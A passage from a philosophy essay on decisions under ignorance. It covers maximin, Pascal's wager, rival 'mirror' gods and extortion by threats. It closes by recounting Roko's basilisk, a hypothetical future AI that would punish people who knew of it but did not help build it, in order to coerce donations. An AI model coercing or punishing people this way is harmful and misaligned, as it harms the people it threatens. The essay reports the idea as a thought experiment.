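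The verdict is also easy to reverse. Suppose you assign probability *p* to a judge who rewards only lit lamps and *q* to one who rewards only dark houses. The expected value of complying minus that of ignoring is 200 × (*p* − *q*) − 1, whatever the probabilities of the other two judges. Complying is therefore better if *p* exceeds *q* by more than 1/200, or half a percentage point. You need less evidence to justify buying the oil if the judge's rewards and punishments are larger. If they were worth a million, an excess of more than one in two million would be enough.

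### Harms without a floor

The derivation assumed a finite list of types, so every option had a worst payoff. But an agent's power to harm you may be unlimited. Suppose you learn that the judge will fine every household the same amount, which could be any whole number. Complying still lowers your payoff by 1, so ignoring is better by 1 whatever the fine. Yet maximin can't distinguish the two options, because the fine could always be larger and so neither has a worst payoff.

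Mosquera, Borm and colleagues (2008), in *Characterizing cautious choice*, give an example of numbered options in which each is better than the one before it in every state, yet all are maximin choices. They don't regard this as a fault, because they take cautious choice to mean trying to avoid disaster, and two options can be equally exposed to disaster even if one is always better. That seems right as a description of caution, but someone who follows it has no reason to save the price of the oil.

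The other rules also have problems when there are infinitely many types. Hurwicz's rule, too, requires a worst payoff. The Laplace rule fails because equal probabilities for every whole number can't add up to 1. Their total is infinite if each is above zero, and zero otherwise. Minimax regret favors ignoring this judge, since complying always has a regret of 1 and ignoring has none. But if the judge may fine lit and dark houses different amounts, again without limit, neither option's regret has an upper bound.

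The first claim is strongest here because the possible harm has no limit, so no option is safe for anyone, however large a loss they can tolerate. If the harm were limited, an option could be safe for someone who can tolerate a large enough loss.

### How to count the types

In the original table, with free oil, you could split the judge who rewards only lit lamps into a bearded one and a clean-shaven one, and leave the other three judges unchanged. The average would then be 2 for complying and −2 for ignoring, which breaks the tie under the Laplace rule even though you have learned nothing about what the judge wants. Maximin, Hurwicz's rule and minimax regret still give a tie, because duplicating a column adds no new payoff or regret.

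Gustafsson suggests a non-arbitrary way to count states: treat two states as distinct only if some possible option would have different outcomes in them. He warns that this would probably increase the number of states enormously. For example, whether the agent has a beard seems irrelevant, but it could distinguish two states because leaving out a comb is a possible option.

Multiplying the agent types does no harm if every type splits into the same number. Suppose you list the types as complete rules, as in the judge's table, and then add a new option to which the judge could respond in two ways. Every rule on the old list splits into exactly two, so the averages for complying and ignoring don't change. The beard caused trouble because it split only one type.

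Counting possibilities can still badly mislead you once you have evidence. Schwarz, in *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance*, imagines that you have seen a thousand ravens, all of them black, and must bet on the colour of the next. There are more ways for a raven not to be black than to be black, so if you gave each way the same probability, you would bet against black.

Another response is to do without a list of types. In *A Characterization of Optimality Criteria for Decision Making under Complete Ignorance*, Ben Larbi, Konieczny and Marquis (2010) assume that you know only the set of consequences each option might have. With oil at 1, complying might bring 99 or −101 and ignoring might bring 100 or −100, and you know nothing about which payoffs go together. They show that Arrow and Hurwicz's result still holds, so only the best and worst consequences count. Without types there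 are no columns to split, but you also can't see that one option dominates another. You could no longer say that leaving the comb was better than merely complying, since each might bring 10 or −10, so this approach avoids the dominance objection only by discarding the information it relied on.

### When some states are worse than others whatever you do

Suppose the danger may be a storm instead of a judge. The storm would flatten your house, but a lit lamp would help you find the door, so complying by lighting the lamp would bring −999 and ignoring would bring −1,000. The worst a judge could do, if there is one, is still −101. Maximin compares only the worst outcome of each option, so under maximin you should now light the lamp because of a difference of 1 in the storm, whatever the judge might do.

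Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, examine cases like this, such as a firm whose best possible result in a recession may be worse than its worst in a boom. They show that when the payoffs in the good and bad states don't overlap, maximin is not the only rule that satisfies Milnor's axioms, which were supposed to single it out. Another rule that satisfies them compares options only by their worst payoff in the good states. Under that rule you would leave the lamp unlit, since −100 is better than −101.

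Symmetry is the only one of Milnor's axioms that compares payoffs in different states, and it does so by exchanging them. You can't move a payoff of −1,000 into the judge's column if no judge could do that much damage. If the ranges of possible payoffs in different states overlap by more than a single point, and you add an axiom about mixing every option with the same fixed prospect, maximin is again the only rule that satisfies the axioms.

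The tie between the options doesn't depend on any of this. A type and its mirror contain the same payoffs in a different order, so you never have to compare a storm with a judge. If the lamp were no help in a storm and the oil were free, complying and ignoring would still tie. Puppe and Schlag instead cast doubt on the idea that people who don't know the probabilities must attend to the worst state.

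### Is anyone in symmetric ignorance?

Schwarz doubts that anyone is ever unable to assign even vague probabilities. In his example, you find a plastic bag in a park, and someone offers you a million pounds unless the bag contains a red tetrahedron with the letters "R.H.S." on it in green ink, in which case you owe them a penny. If you followed maximin, you would refuse, but you should of course accept. He thinks we always have probabilities because there is no good way to decide without them.

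The example works because we know a fair amount about plastic bags. We know much less about gods and distant civilisations, and we can't infer from the bag that we have probabilities for what they want. But the example does show what happens if you treat every possibility you can't exclude the same way, even though you have evidence about them.

The same mistake is possible in the judge's case. Suppose you have heard a rumour that the judge wants lamps lit. If such rumours are even slightly more common when judges do want lamps lit, you have some evidence, and very little is enough to justify buying the oil. The options would still tie if all that counted was whether the rumour excludes any type of judge, because it excludes none and the list of types remains symmetric. But to insist on the tie, you would have to ignore the rumour or have some reason to think it equally likely whether or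 not the judge wants lamps lit.

Perhaps you can't tell whether the rumour is evidence for or against buying oil, because people who wanted to get you into trouble might have started it. This kind of ignorance is more believable than an exact balance. In that position, knowing that the oil has a cost of 1 may not settle whether buying it is a mistake, especially if you hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one.

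## Pascal's wager and the gods who would punish the wager

The longest argument about the first claim concerns a bet on God that the French mathematician Blaise Pascal (1623–1662) described in notes published after his death as the *Pensées*. Pascal grants that reason cannot tell us whether God exists, but argues that we should believe because belief is the best bet. One of the oldest objections is that some other god might punish us for making that bet.

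Pascal thinks many people can't believe at will, so he asks you to live as believers do, taking holy water and having masses said, until belief comes. Below, "believing" refers to this whole process.

### The bet that cannot lose

Pascal's first argument uses no probabilities. "If you gain, you gain all; if you lose, you lose nothing," he writes. The encyclopedia article *Pascal's Wager* sets this out as a table:

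| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| **Believe** | Gain all | Status quo |
| **Don't believe** | Misery | Status quo |

Believing superdominates not believing. The worst outcome of believing, the status quo, is as good as the best outcome of not believing, and if God exists, believing is much better. If the table is right, a believer risks nothing, so the first claim is false in this case.

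Pascal imagines an opponent who replies that he may be wagering too much, since a religious life takes time and rules out some pleasures. Suppose the status quo is worth 0 and a religious life lowers that by 1. If there is no God, believing then brings −1 and not believing brings 0, so believing no longer superdominates. But the worst case of believing, −1, is still far better than misery, the worst case of not believing, so you would still believe under maximin.

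Near the end of the passage, Pascal denies that believers lose anything. He says they become humble, grateful and generous, and so gain in this life as well. That would restore superdominance, but some religious lives may not turn out that way.

### The infinite prize

Pascal's main answer to the opponent is that the prize is worth the price. Suppose you stake your one life on a fair coin, and heads wins you three. The bet has an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 lives, so it is worth more than your stake. An eternity of happiness is worth more than three lives, and Pascal treats it as infinite. The letters here stand for any finite payoffs:

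| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| **Believe** | ∞ | *f* |
| **Don't believe** | *g* | *h* |

If *p* is your probability that God exists, believing has an expected value of ∞ × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*) = ∞. Not believing has an expected value of *g* × *p* + *h* × (1 − *p*), which is finite. The result is the same whether *p* is a half or one in a billion, because any positive number times ∞ is ∞. The sacrifices of a religious life don't change the result either, because ∞ minus a finite loss is still ∞.

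Someone in complete ignorance has no value of *p* to put into this formula. Pasternack (2012), in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, nonetheless counts the wager as a decision under ignorance, because you need to know only that *p* is above zero. This is a weak assumption, but Pascal's critics can make the same assumption about other gods.

### One more column

Now add a god who rewards people for not believing and punishes them for believing.

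| | Pascal's God exists | A god who rewards unbelief exists | No god exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Believe** | Gain all | Misery | Status quo |
| **Don't believe** | Misery | Gain all | Status quo |

With the new god added, neither option superdominates the other, and both have the same worst case. The new god is Pascal's with the rewards and punishments swapped, so the options tie for the same reason that complying and ignoring did with the unknown judge. If a religious life lowers the payoff by 1, that loss now counts against it, just as the price of the oil counted against lighting the lamp.

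Unbelievers can use the objection without believing in this god, as long as they can't rule it out. In *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, Duncan notes that the critic Leslie Stephen seems to have been the first to use such a god against Pascal, in 1898, although Hume's Philo had already imagined a deity who favours sceptics.

In Duncan's own version, the gods save the people they favour and let the rest cease to exist, without tormenting anyone. The worst outcome of either option is then an ordinary life with nothing after it, so both options are safe if you can tolerate that. You may still miss an enormous reward, but the first claim is true only if some god might do something worse than leave you dead.

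### From the imam to Odin

The eighteenth-century philosopher Denis Diderot dismissed the wager by remarking that an imam could reason the same way. If one god saves only Christians and another saves only Muslims, following either religion has infinite expected value, so the wager gives no reason to choose one over the other.

As Duncan points out, this doesn't help unbelievers, whose expected value is still finite. If we add a possible god who saves everybody, theirs becomes infinite too. But either that god or the Christian one would save a Christian, while only the new god would save an unbeliever. So unbelief still looks like the worse bet until we also add a god who saves only sceptics.

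The philosopher Antony Flew titled a 1960 article "Is Pascal's Wager the Only Safe Bet?" Once the table has a column for a god who punishes the wager, neither making the wager nor refusing it is safe.

J. L. Mackie added to the list of rivals in his 1982 defence of atheism, *The Miracle of Theism*. He wrote that the church that offers salvation might be that of the Anabaptists, the Mormons, the Sunni Muslims, or the worshippers of Kali or Odin. Feser (2025), in *Mackie on Pascal's Wager*, replies that you risk an infinite loss only by rejecting a religion that threatens eternal damnation, so the others don't matter. Feser accepts that this shorter list still contains more than one religion.

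James Cargile showed in 1966 how easily anyone can invent more gods. For every real number *x*, he imagined a god who prefers contemplating *x* to any other activity. There are too many of these gods for each to have a positive probability. If each is supposed to be the only god, at most one can exist, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. At most ten of them can have a probability of at least a tenth, at most a hundred can have a probability of at least a hundredth, and so on, so you could put every god with a positive probability on a numbered list. But no numbered list can contain all the real numbers, so almost all of Cargile's gods must have probability zero, even though you can't rule any of them out.

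Pascal needs his God to have a positive probability, and his critics need the same for a god who favours sceptics. Neither side can establish this just by saying that such a god is possible.

### When the infinities have opposite signs

If gods can reward people for ever, perhaps they can also punish people for ever. Jackson and Rogers, in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, give a table in which every option could lead to either outcome. Its last column is a hypothesis without a god, from the philosophers Gregory Mougin and Elliott Sober, that undiscovered laws of nature might give atheists eternal pleasure after death and everyone else eternal pain.

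| | Christianity is true | Islam is true | The laws of nature favour atheists |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Be a Christian** | ∞ | −∞ | −∞ |
| **Be a Muslim** | −∞ | ∞ | −∞ |
| **Be an atheist** | −∞ | −∞ | ∞ |

Finding the expected value of any row means adding ∞ and −∞, which is undefined. If ∞ − ∞ were 0, then (∞ + 1) − ∞ should be 1. But ∞ + 1 is also ∞, so the same sum would have to equal both 0 and 1. Any other finite value leads to the same kind of contradiction.

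The philosopher Alan Hájek has argued that infinite payoffs can make it impossible to evaluate your options, a condition that *Pascal's Wager* calls "decision-theoretic paralysis". This is worse than a tie, which a small known loss could break. Here, subtracting 1 from an option's payoff changes nothing. Better evidence doesn't help either. Even if you were 99% sure of Christianity and gave Islam one chance in a million, the expected value of being a Christian would still be undefined.

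Infinite rewards are a problem for Pascal's wager even without infinite punishments. Suppose you toss a coin and believe in God only if it lands heads. Half of ∞ is ∞, so the coin toss has the same expected value as believing outright. The same is true of believing only if your lottery ticket wins, or of going out for a hamburger, as long as there is some chance that you will end up a believer. Hájek and Antony Duff conclude that Pascal's argument is invalid, because his premises don't show that believing outright is better than any of these alternatives.

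The philosopher Bradley Monton replies that if the coin lands tails, you are back where you started and have the same reason to toss it again, so you will almost certainly believe in the end. But you could make belief less likely with each attempt. Suppose you roll a four-sided die, then a nine-sided one, then a sixteen-sided one, and so on, and believe as soon as you roll a 1. The probability that you never believe is ¾ × 8⁄9 × 15⁄16 × …, which equals one half.

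You can't avoid the problem by doubting Pascal's premises either. If you give them even a small positive probability, the infinite payoff still gives every option an infinite expected value.

### Letting probability decide

An infinite prize shouldn't make probabilities irrelevant. Duncan imagines a choice between two lottery tickets. Someone will draw a ball from an urn that holds 999,999 black balls and one white one. The first ticket wins if the ball is black, and the second wins if it is white. You should obviously take the first ticket, even if the prize is infinite happiness and both tickets therefore have the same infinite expected value.

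The simplest remedy is a rule from the philosopher George Schlesinger, which says that when several options have infinite expected values, you should choose the one most likely to bring the infinite reward. Amanda Askell has proposed a similar principle. Duncan prefers to replace ∞ with a finite number *H*, as large as you like. Suppose *p* is the probability of a god who favours Christians and *s* the probability of one who favours sceptics. Christianity is then the better choice if

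*p* − *s* > *c* / *H*,

where *c* collects all the costs and benefits in this life. It is the calculation we made for the lamp oil, except that *H* is so large that almost any difference between the probabilities is enough.

Jackson and Rogers keep eternal rewards but assume that nobody can enjoy or suffer an infinite amount at any one moment. They add up each option's payoffs over longer and longer periods and see what ratio the totals approach. If one heaven brings 1 unit of happiness a day and another brings 100, both totals grow without limit, but the second is always a hundred times the first.

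In their example, a man called Peter gives atheism a probability of 50%, and gives 20% to the view that everyone goes to heaven. Another 20% goes to two views on which the afterlife eventually ends. The rest goes to simplified versions of four religions with eternal rewards for their followers and eternal punishments for everyone else:

| | Peter's probability | Reward per year | Punishment per year | Expected value of believing, per year in the long run |
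|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Islam** | 3% | 10 | −20 | 1.5 |
| **Mormonism** | 3% | 10 | −10 | 1.2 |
| **Hinduism** | 3% | 10 | −10 | 1.2 |
| **Christianity** | 1% | 10 | −20 | 0.9 |

Any other belief has an expected value of 0.6. Peter should therefore become a Muslim, even though he thinks atheism is more than sixteen times as likely, because if atheism is true, the consequences of choosing correctly last only a hundred years.

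Islam does better than Mormonism and Hinduism only because Peter assumes that its hell is worse. Disturbingly, the method makes a religion a better bet the crueller its god is said to be. Being a Muslim instead of an atheist is worth 0.03 × (10 + 20) = 0.9 a year to Peter, and being a Christian is worth 0.01 × (10 + 20) = 0.3. If the Christian punishment were 90 a year, being a Christian would be worth 0.01 × (10 + 90) = 1, and Peter should convert even though he thinks Islam is three times as likely. Jackson and Rogers acknowledge a similar problem with rewards. If there were no limit to the pleasure a person could feel, a religion that promised enough of it would be the best bet, however improbable it was.

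All these methods make it possible to compare options that ∞ had made incomparable, but none of them establishes which god is more probable. If you give a god and its mirror type the same probability, their rewards and punishments cancel out again.

### Gods with a tradition

The philosopher Jeff Jordan thinks that invented gods, such as one who cares about the colour of your slippers, are less probable than gods whom people worship. In his view, we may ignore a religious hypothesis that has no living tradition behind it, much as we ignore the possibility that a tossed coin will stay in the air. Generations of thoughtful people have examined the traditional religions but not the invented gods.

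Pasternack objects that earlier generations may have been as intelligent as we are without knowing as much. Isaac Newton was no cleverer than Thomas Aquinas, but he understood inertia, which Pasternack thinks undermines one of Aquinas's arguments for God. Traditions also taught for centuries that demons caused disease. If a tradition has often been wrong where we can check it, its age is weak evidence for its other claims.

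Even if you consider only traditional religions, you have to choose among them. Saka (2001), in *Pascal's Wager and the Many Gods Objection*, argues that Buddhism and other sincerely held religions are enough to defeat the wager. Another defender of Pascal, James Franklin, replies that the wager was addressed to worldly Parisians in 1660, who took only Catholicism and atheism seriously. But Saka points out that those Parisians also knew about Judaism, Islam, Greek and Roman paganism and several kinds of Protestantism.

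*Pascal, Pascalberg, and friends* (2020) argues that some people are blameless, or even praiseworthy, for ignoring all religions but one when they consider the wager. The religion can differ from person to person, so there could be a Jewish Pascal and a Muslim Pascal as well as a Christian one. This may be right about blame, but someone can be blameless for ignoring a danger and still be harmed by it, so the argument doesn't show that any of these Pascals has found a safe option.

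Tradition provides some evidence if a god who wants our worship is likely to tell us so, because we would then expect that god to have scriptures and followers. By the same reasoning, the lack of a scripture about slippers is evidence against a god who wants us to wear them. The lack of a sceptics' scripture is much weaker evidence against a god who wants us to doubt, since that god would have little reason to send prophets.

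### Any religion rather than none

Some defenders of the wager settle for the weaker conclusion that we should choose a religion and hope it is the right one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* gives two replies. Infinite rewards might come from something other than a god, such as a machine that gives pleasure to everyone whatever they believe. Or a god might punish those who wager on it and reward those who don't, like the "perverse master" Michael Martin imagined.

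A less perverse god might be jealous. Jackson and Rogers credit this possibility to Homer Simpson, who worries that if we have chosen the wrong god, we make the right one angrier every time we go to church. Such a god might let atheists cease to exist but torment the followers of its rivals, which would make atheism less risky than most religions.

Jackson and Rogers reply with an analogy. One of your children comes to your golden wedding party with a present you didn't quite want, and the other ignores the invitation and says that you don't exist. You would presumably prefer the first child, and Jackson and Rogers suggest that God would too. They also point out that many religions ask for the same things, such as prayer and help for the poor, so a follower of the wrong one would do much of what the right one requires. That is a fair point about similar religions. But the analogy is persuasive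 only if God's feelings are like a parent's, and someone who knows nothing about the agent can't assume that. Jackson and Rogers accept that people who think a jealous god likely enough may have reason not to practise any religion.

### Gods that fail a formal test

Pasternack tries to exclude strange gods without relying on tradition or evidence. He finds several requirements already contained in the idea of making a reasoned bet.

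To be worth betting on, a god must respond consistently to the same choice. A trickster such as the Norse god Loki might reward one follower and punish the next on a whim, so you can't fill in the payoffs in the decision table. A god must also treat some choices differently from others, or you gain nothing by betting on it. You can't sensibly bet on a deceiver who corrupts your reasoning, because you would then have to distrust the reasoning that led you to the bet. Pasternack also excludes gods who send people to heaven or hell over something trivial, such as slippers, based on Kant's view that practical reason presupposes a just universe.

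Each test gives you a reason not to choose a particular god, but a reason not to worship Loki doesn't show that Loki can't hurt you. To restore safety, you would have to remove his column from the table. A column can be harmless if the payoff is the same in every row, as with a god who saves everybody, but a trickster's column could contain any payoffs.

A god who rewards honest doubt would pass the first three tests. It would probably pass the fourth too, because intellectual honesty is not trivial. The objection that such a god would unjustly exclude honest believers applies equally to a god who excludes honest doubters.

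### The simplest god

When several theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. The philosophers William Lycan and George Schlesinger apply this principle to gods. An absolutely perfect being is simple to describe, because all its other traditional attributes follow from its perfection, while a god who is fond of a particular number leaves a great deal unexplained. So Pascal's God, if we think of him as perfect, should have a higher probability than his rivals.

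Even if a perfect god is the most probable one, Duncan thinks such a god would not reward only believers, because people can be innocently mistaken about religion and it would be wrong to deny them salvation for it. Philip Quinn has answered that nobody deserves eternal happiness, so God does no injustice by giving it only to some. Duncan replies with the example of a teacher who gives Halloween sweets to every child except one with red hair. None of the children had earned any sweets, but the teacher has still done something wrong.

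This also counts against a god who saves only sceptics, but Duncan thinks it counts less. The wager assumes that the evidence for God is insufficient. If so, sceptics believe what the evidence supports, and a god who favours them at least rewards a virtue. Scripture gives the Christian god an advantage, but Duncan considers it very small. He concludes that both gods are extremely improbable and that nobody can reliably judge which is more probable.

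He gets this result by rating the New Testament as very weak evidence, and he lists his reasons without defending them in detail. A reader who trusts the New Testament more could reasonably decide the other way. Neither side is reasoning from anything close to complete ignorance, since both assume that the agent is morally good and disagree about what a good agent would do.

Duncan argues that if the god is not good, both sides lose their advantages, because we have no moral reason to expect an imperfect god to prefer sceptics and no scripture describes one who prefers Christians. He therefore finds no reason to think either kind of imperfect god more likely.

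### Probabilities that settle down

Paul Bartha treats the wager as a series of decisions. You assign each god a probability and work out how attractive a bet each one is. You then raise the probabilities of the attractive gods, lower the others, and repeat. Bartha compares this to natural selection, in which successful types become more common. He accepts only probabilities that this process leaves unchanged. *Pascal's Wager* reports that he shows some of these probabilities favour a god like Pascal's.

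In a simplified version of such a process, there are two gods who offer equal rewards, each only to its own followers. The value of betting on a god is then proportional to its probability. As in models of evolution, each round multiplies a god's probability by the value of betting on it, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Probabilities of 51% and 49% become about 52% and 48% after one round, and after seven rounds the first god has a probability of over 99%. If both gods start at 50%, they stay there.

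So the process can turn a slight preference into near certainty, but it doesn't create a preference where you had none. It is also hard to see why the first god should have become more probable, since you have learned nothing new about either god, only that one was a slightly better bet.

### What a wagerer has to know

Feser concedes that Mackie's objection succeeds against people who find no religion more plausible than another. He thinks the wager can help persuade someone who already finds the case for Christianity strong but can't shake off some doubts. Christianity teaches that original sin has damaged our ability to see the truth, so such a person might suspect that this damage causes their doubts. Feser compares this person to the mathematician John Nash, who in a film about his life learns to ignore his hallucinations because he has good reason to think them unreal.

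This breaks the symmetry, because the person has evidence that favours one god over its mirror type. The explanation of the doubts is less secure, because any religion could teach that doubt is a symptom of a fault in the doubter, and its followers could use that teaching to dismiss good objections along with bad ones.

The other successful replies also depend on beliefs about the agent. To rely on tradition, you have to think that a god who wants worship would make itself known, and that the right people have reported it. To rely on simplicity, you have to think that the simplest god would also demand belief. If you weigh punishments as Jackson and Rogers do, you need to know how severe each god would be. You still have to be right about which god the evidence favours, however large the reward.

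Even good evidence for Pascal's God doesn't make belief safe in the sense of having a tolerable worst case. If you find him a thousand times as probable as a god who punishes belief, believing may be a much better bet, but it could still end in misery. To make belief safe, you would have to know enough to rule out the god who punishes it, or at least to limit what that god could do to you.

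## Whether seeking safety can be the most dangerous choice

A god who punishes people for taking Pascal's wager punishes them for trying to be safe. The possibility of such a god shows that caution could have the worst outcome, but that possibility alone doesn't show that caution is a worse choice than boldness.

### What ignorance alone supports

Suppose again that the judge can tell whether a household complies out of respect or only for safety, and that rewards and punishments are worth 10 and −10. Of the eight agent types, two punish households that comply for safety and reward those that ignore the demand, two do the reverse, and four treat both groups the same. So complying for safety could leave a household 20 worse off or 20 better off than ignoring the demand.

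Let *a* be the probability that the judge punishes complying for safety and rewards ignoring, and *b* the probability of the reverse. If the oil is free, ignoring has the higher expected value by 20 × (*a* − *b*). To say that caution is worse, you have to believe that *a* is greater than *b*, which is a claim about the judge. Comparing worst cases doesn't help, since each option could bring −10. Caution would have the lowest worst-case payoff only if the judge punished it more harshly, and you would have to know that too.

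Not knowing what the agent rewards or punishes is a slight reason against precautions that cost money, as it was when the lamp oil cost 1. But a difference of 1 is too small to make lighting the lamp dangerous.

Defending the comparison therefore requires some belief about the agent. For example, it might examine our motives, threaten only people who give in, or promise so much that a cautious person could never justify refusing.

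### A judge of motives

In *The Will to Believe*, the American philosopher William James argues that it can be reasonable to hold religious beliefs that science can't establish. But he dislikes Pascal's wager as a way of reaching them, because he thinks it reduces faith to "the language of the gaming-table". In a passage abridged in PBS's *The Question of God*, he says that if we were in God's place, we would probably enjoy denying the infinite reward to people who came to believe this way.

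James assumes that God feels about calculating believers as we would, an assumption Hume's speaker warned against. We could instead assume that God doesn't mind why people begin practising a religion. Parents who pay a child to practise the piano hope that the child will come to like music, and they aren't offended if the first hundred lessons are about the money. Similarly, Pascal's holy water and masses are supposed to lead to real belief. If this works, a god who looked at your motives when you died would find a sincere believer, so James's god has to hold your original motives against you.

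Suppose James is right, though. What should you do? You might decide not to wager because that now looks safer, but then you would be refusing for the same kind of reason that made the wager offensive. If the judge cares only about whether people act for safety, the table needs four rows:

| | Punishes acting for safety | Rewards acting for safety |
|---|---|---|
| **Comply out of respect** | 10 | −10 |
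| **Comply for safety** | −10 | 10 |
| **Ignore out of honest doubt** | 10 | −10 |
| **Ignore for safety** | −10 | 10 |

Even if you were certain of the first column, you couldn't use that knowledge to protect yourself. You can choose whether to light a lamp, but you can't make yourself act out of respect or honest doubt just because it would be safer. The second claim may be true of this judge, but a frightened person can't use it to decide what to do.

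### An argument for not believing

A god might also punish belief regardless of motive. Martin (1983), in *Pascal's Wager as an Argument for Not Believing in God*, imagines a Perverse Master who forever torments anyone who believes in any supernatural being, including the Perverse Master, and gives everyone else infinite bliss. Believing in the Perverse Master is a terrible bet, because both he and Pascal's God would punish it. Martin then compares believing in God with believing in neither. He treats the infinite rewards and punishments as cancelling out, which leaves only the payoffs in a world without gods, where he thinks unbelief does better.

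As we saw, infinities of opposite sign don't cancel. We can repair the argument with Duncan's large finite number *H*. Let the payoffs in a world without gods be 1 for unbelief and −1 for belief:

| | God exists | The Perverse Master exists | Neither exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Believe in God** | *H* | −*H* | −1 |
| **Believe in neither** | −*H* | *H* | 1 |

If the three columns have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, unbelief has the higher expected value by

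2*H* × (*p*₂ − *p*₁) + 2*p*₃.

Martin assumes that a god who punishes belief is as probable as one who rewards it. The first term is then zero, and unbelief wins by 2*p*₃. As with the lamp oil, a very small difference in probability in favor of the god who rewards belief would reverse this result.

Martin thinks the method is general, because for any god with infinite rewards and punishments we can imagine others who cancel them. He adds an Anti-Perverse Master, who rewards people for believing in the Perverse Master or in himself and does nothing to anyone else. But two gods would now punish someone for believing in the Perverse Master, and only one would reward them. Rewards and punishments of equal size cancel here only if the Anti-Perverse Master is as probable as the other two gods together.

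A believer could reply with yet another god, whom nobody has cancelled. Martin answers that the unbeliever can then add one more, and that in the long run everything cancels. But if the two sides take turns forever, belief is ahead after each of the believer's turns and level after each of the unbeliever's, so the total never settles. Martin also argues, more modestly, that if believers admit that some rival god has a positive probability, an unbeliever can turn their own argument against them. That is a fair way to embarrass a defender of the wager, though it doesn't establish which god is more probable.

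Even if the possible rewards and punishments did cancel out, the result would depend on how belief affects ordinary life. Martin says that worship takes time and money, that believing something false is bad in itself, and that people who expect no divine help have to deal with their own problems. Pascal thought believers gained in this life, and if he was right, the result would favour belief. In both cases, the worse choice is no more dangerous than the other. Martin's believer does slightly worse than his unbeliever, but either could end up in endless torment.

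### A god who cares how you live

Martin's 1990 book *Atheism* contains a different argument, now known as the atheist's wager. Suppose a god, if there is one, is benevolent and rewards everyone who has lived well, whether or not they believed. If there is no god, a good life still leaves something good behind, and an evil life leaves harm. A good life then superdominates an evil one, and belief makes no difference.

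The premise that the god judges only conduct makes religious belief unnecessary, but it doesn't support the claim that belief is dangerous. Another version of the argument does support that claim, because it adds that the god rewards honest disbelief and punishes dishonest belief. The possibility of Pascal's God would offset either version, since he requires belief however well you live.

Smilansky (2022), in *Reversing Pascal*, argues that a god who cares about morality would make religion the riskier choice. He begins with the puzzle that many apparently religious people steal or have affairs for years. This would be foolish if they firmly believed that an all-knowing God would severely punish them for it, just as it would be foolish to speed past a police car.

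Smilansky concludes that many religious people who commit adultery or fraud don't really believe in God, or believe only weakly. Some may be weak-willed or irrational, but they carefully hide their affairs from their spouses and their frauds from the tax authorities, so they can control themselves and think ahead when they expect someone to catch them. If he is right, their prayers and what they teach their children about God are a pretence, and a moral God would presumably punish them more than a secular adulterer, who doesn't have to pretend to believe.

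Suppose God punishes serious wrongdoing with a loss of 100 if the wrongdoer is secular and 150 if the wrongdoer is religious. If you would have a 20% chance of serious wrongdoing in a secular life, your expected loss in that life is 0.2 × 100 = 20. A religious life has a lower expected loss only if it reduces the chance of wrongdoing below 20/150, or about 13%.

Smilansky accepts that his conclusion would change if religion greatly reduced wrongdoing, or if only a tiny minority of believers were serious wrongdoers. He doubts both, and points out that Japan, the Czech Republic and the Scandinavian countries have little religion and little crime. This is weak evidence, as he more or less concedes, because those countries differ from others in many ways besides religion. He also reports that religious people admit to somewhat less infidelity, though they may have more reason to hide it.

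The argument also assumes that God doesn't punish unbelief itself. In the example, if God took 15 from everyone who failed to worship, the secular life would have an expected loss of 35, compared with 30 for a religious life with the same 20% chance of wrongdoing. Smilansky's case would also be weaker if God gave credit for outward observance alone, perhaps because people who keep coming to services may yet improve.

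This God might object to someone who stayed secular out of self-interest. Smilansky replies that Pascal's wager is self-interested too, and that a person who fears becoming a hypocrite as well as a wrongdoer is choosing the moral path. The second reply works for people whose real concern is to avoid living a lie, but it doesn't help the person who wanted a safe option in order to avoid hell.

### Threats against people who give in

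An agent may have no interest in your motives and simply want your money. Suppose the judge's servants go from house to house and threaten to burn down any house that doesn't pay. Let *q* be the chance that a household yields, *g* what the judge gains if it does, *k* the cost of carrying out a refused threat, and *c* the cost of making the threat at all. On average, a threat pays when

*qg* − (1 − *q*)*k* − *c* > 0,

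which is the same as *q* > (*k* + *c*) / (*g* + *k*). With *g* = 10, *k* = 4 and *c* = 1, threats pay when *q* is above 5/14, or about 36%.

If the judge knows which households yield, it will make an average profit of 9 by threatening a household that always pays and lose 5 by threatening one that never does. So it threatens only the first kind. Each time the servants are at the door, paying may well be the cautious choice, because a house is worth more than the fee. But they come because the household always pays. If the fee is 10 a year and your house is worth 60, you will have paid more than the value of the house by the seventh year.

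If the judge can't tell the households apart, one household's caution can make the village more dangerous, mostly for others, because the judge's decision to threaten depends on how many households would yield. In a village of a hundred households where 35 would yield, the judge does worse by threatening everyone, since the average result is 3.5 − 2.6 − 1 = −0.1. If one more household becomes cautious, the average rises to 3.6 − 2.56 − 1 = 0.04. The judge now does slightly better by threatening everyone, and the 64 households that refuse to yield lose their homes.

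This is a real reason to think caution worse than boldness, and it requires only that the judge punishes for gain, not that we guess what a god finds offensive. Suppose instead that the judge enjoys burning down houses, so that carrying out a threat is worth 2 to it rather than −4. Its average result is then 10*q* + 2 × (1 − *q*) − 1 = 8*q* + 1, which is above zero even if nobody ever pays. Refusing gives no protection against a judge like this, and little against one who burns down a few houses at a loss to frighten the next village.

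You also have to be known as someone who refuses. A household that secretly resolves never to pay is no less likely to be threatened. And if the judge has already made the threat and will certainly carry it out, your policy has failed to deter it. Paying could be the better choice on that occasion, which is why a policy of refusing is hard to keep.

### Roko's basilisk

In 2010 Roko, a user of the website LessWrong, applied this kind of reasoning to an agent that doesn't yet exist. According to LessWrong, he imagined a future artificial intelligence so concerned for human welfare that it would want people to have built it as early as possible. It might therefore punish anyone who had known about the dangers facing humanity but hadn't given all their spare income to help, since fear of this punishment would make people give more. Roko thought the AI would single out those who had considered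 the argument, so if he was right, merely reading it put you at risk. The idea became known as Roko's basilisk, after a legendary reptile that kills with a glance. Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI of this kind.

A careful person who wanted to be safe from an unknown agent would try to work out what it punishes, but on Roko's account, doing this would make them a target.

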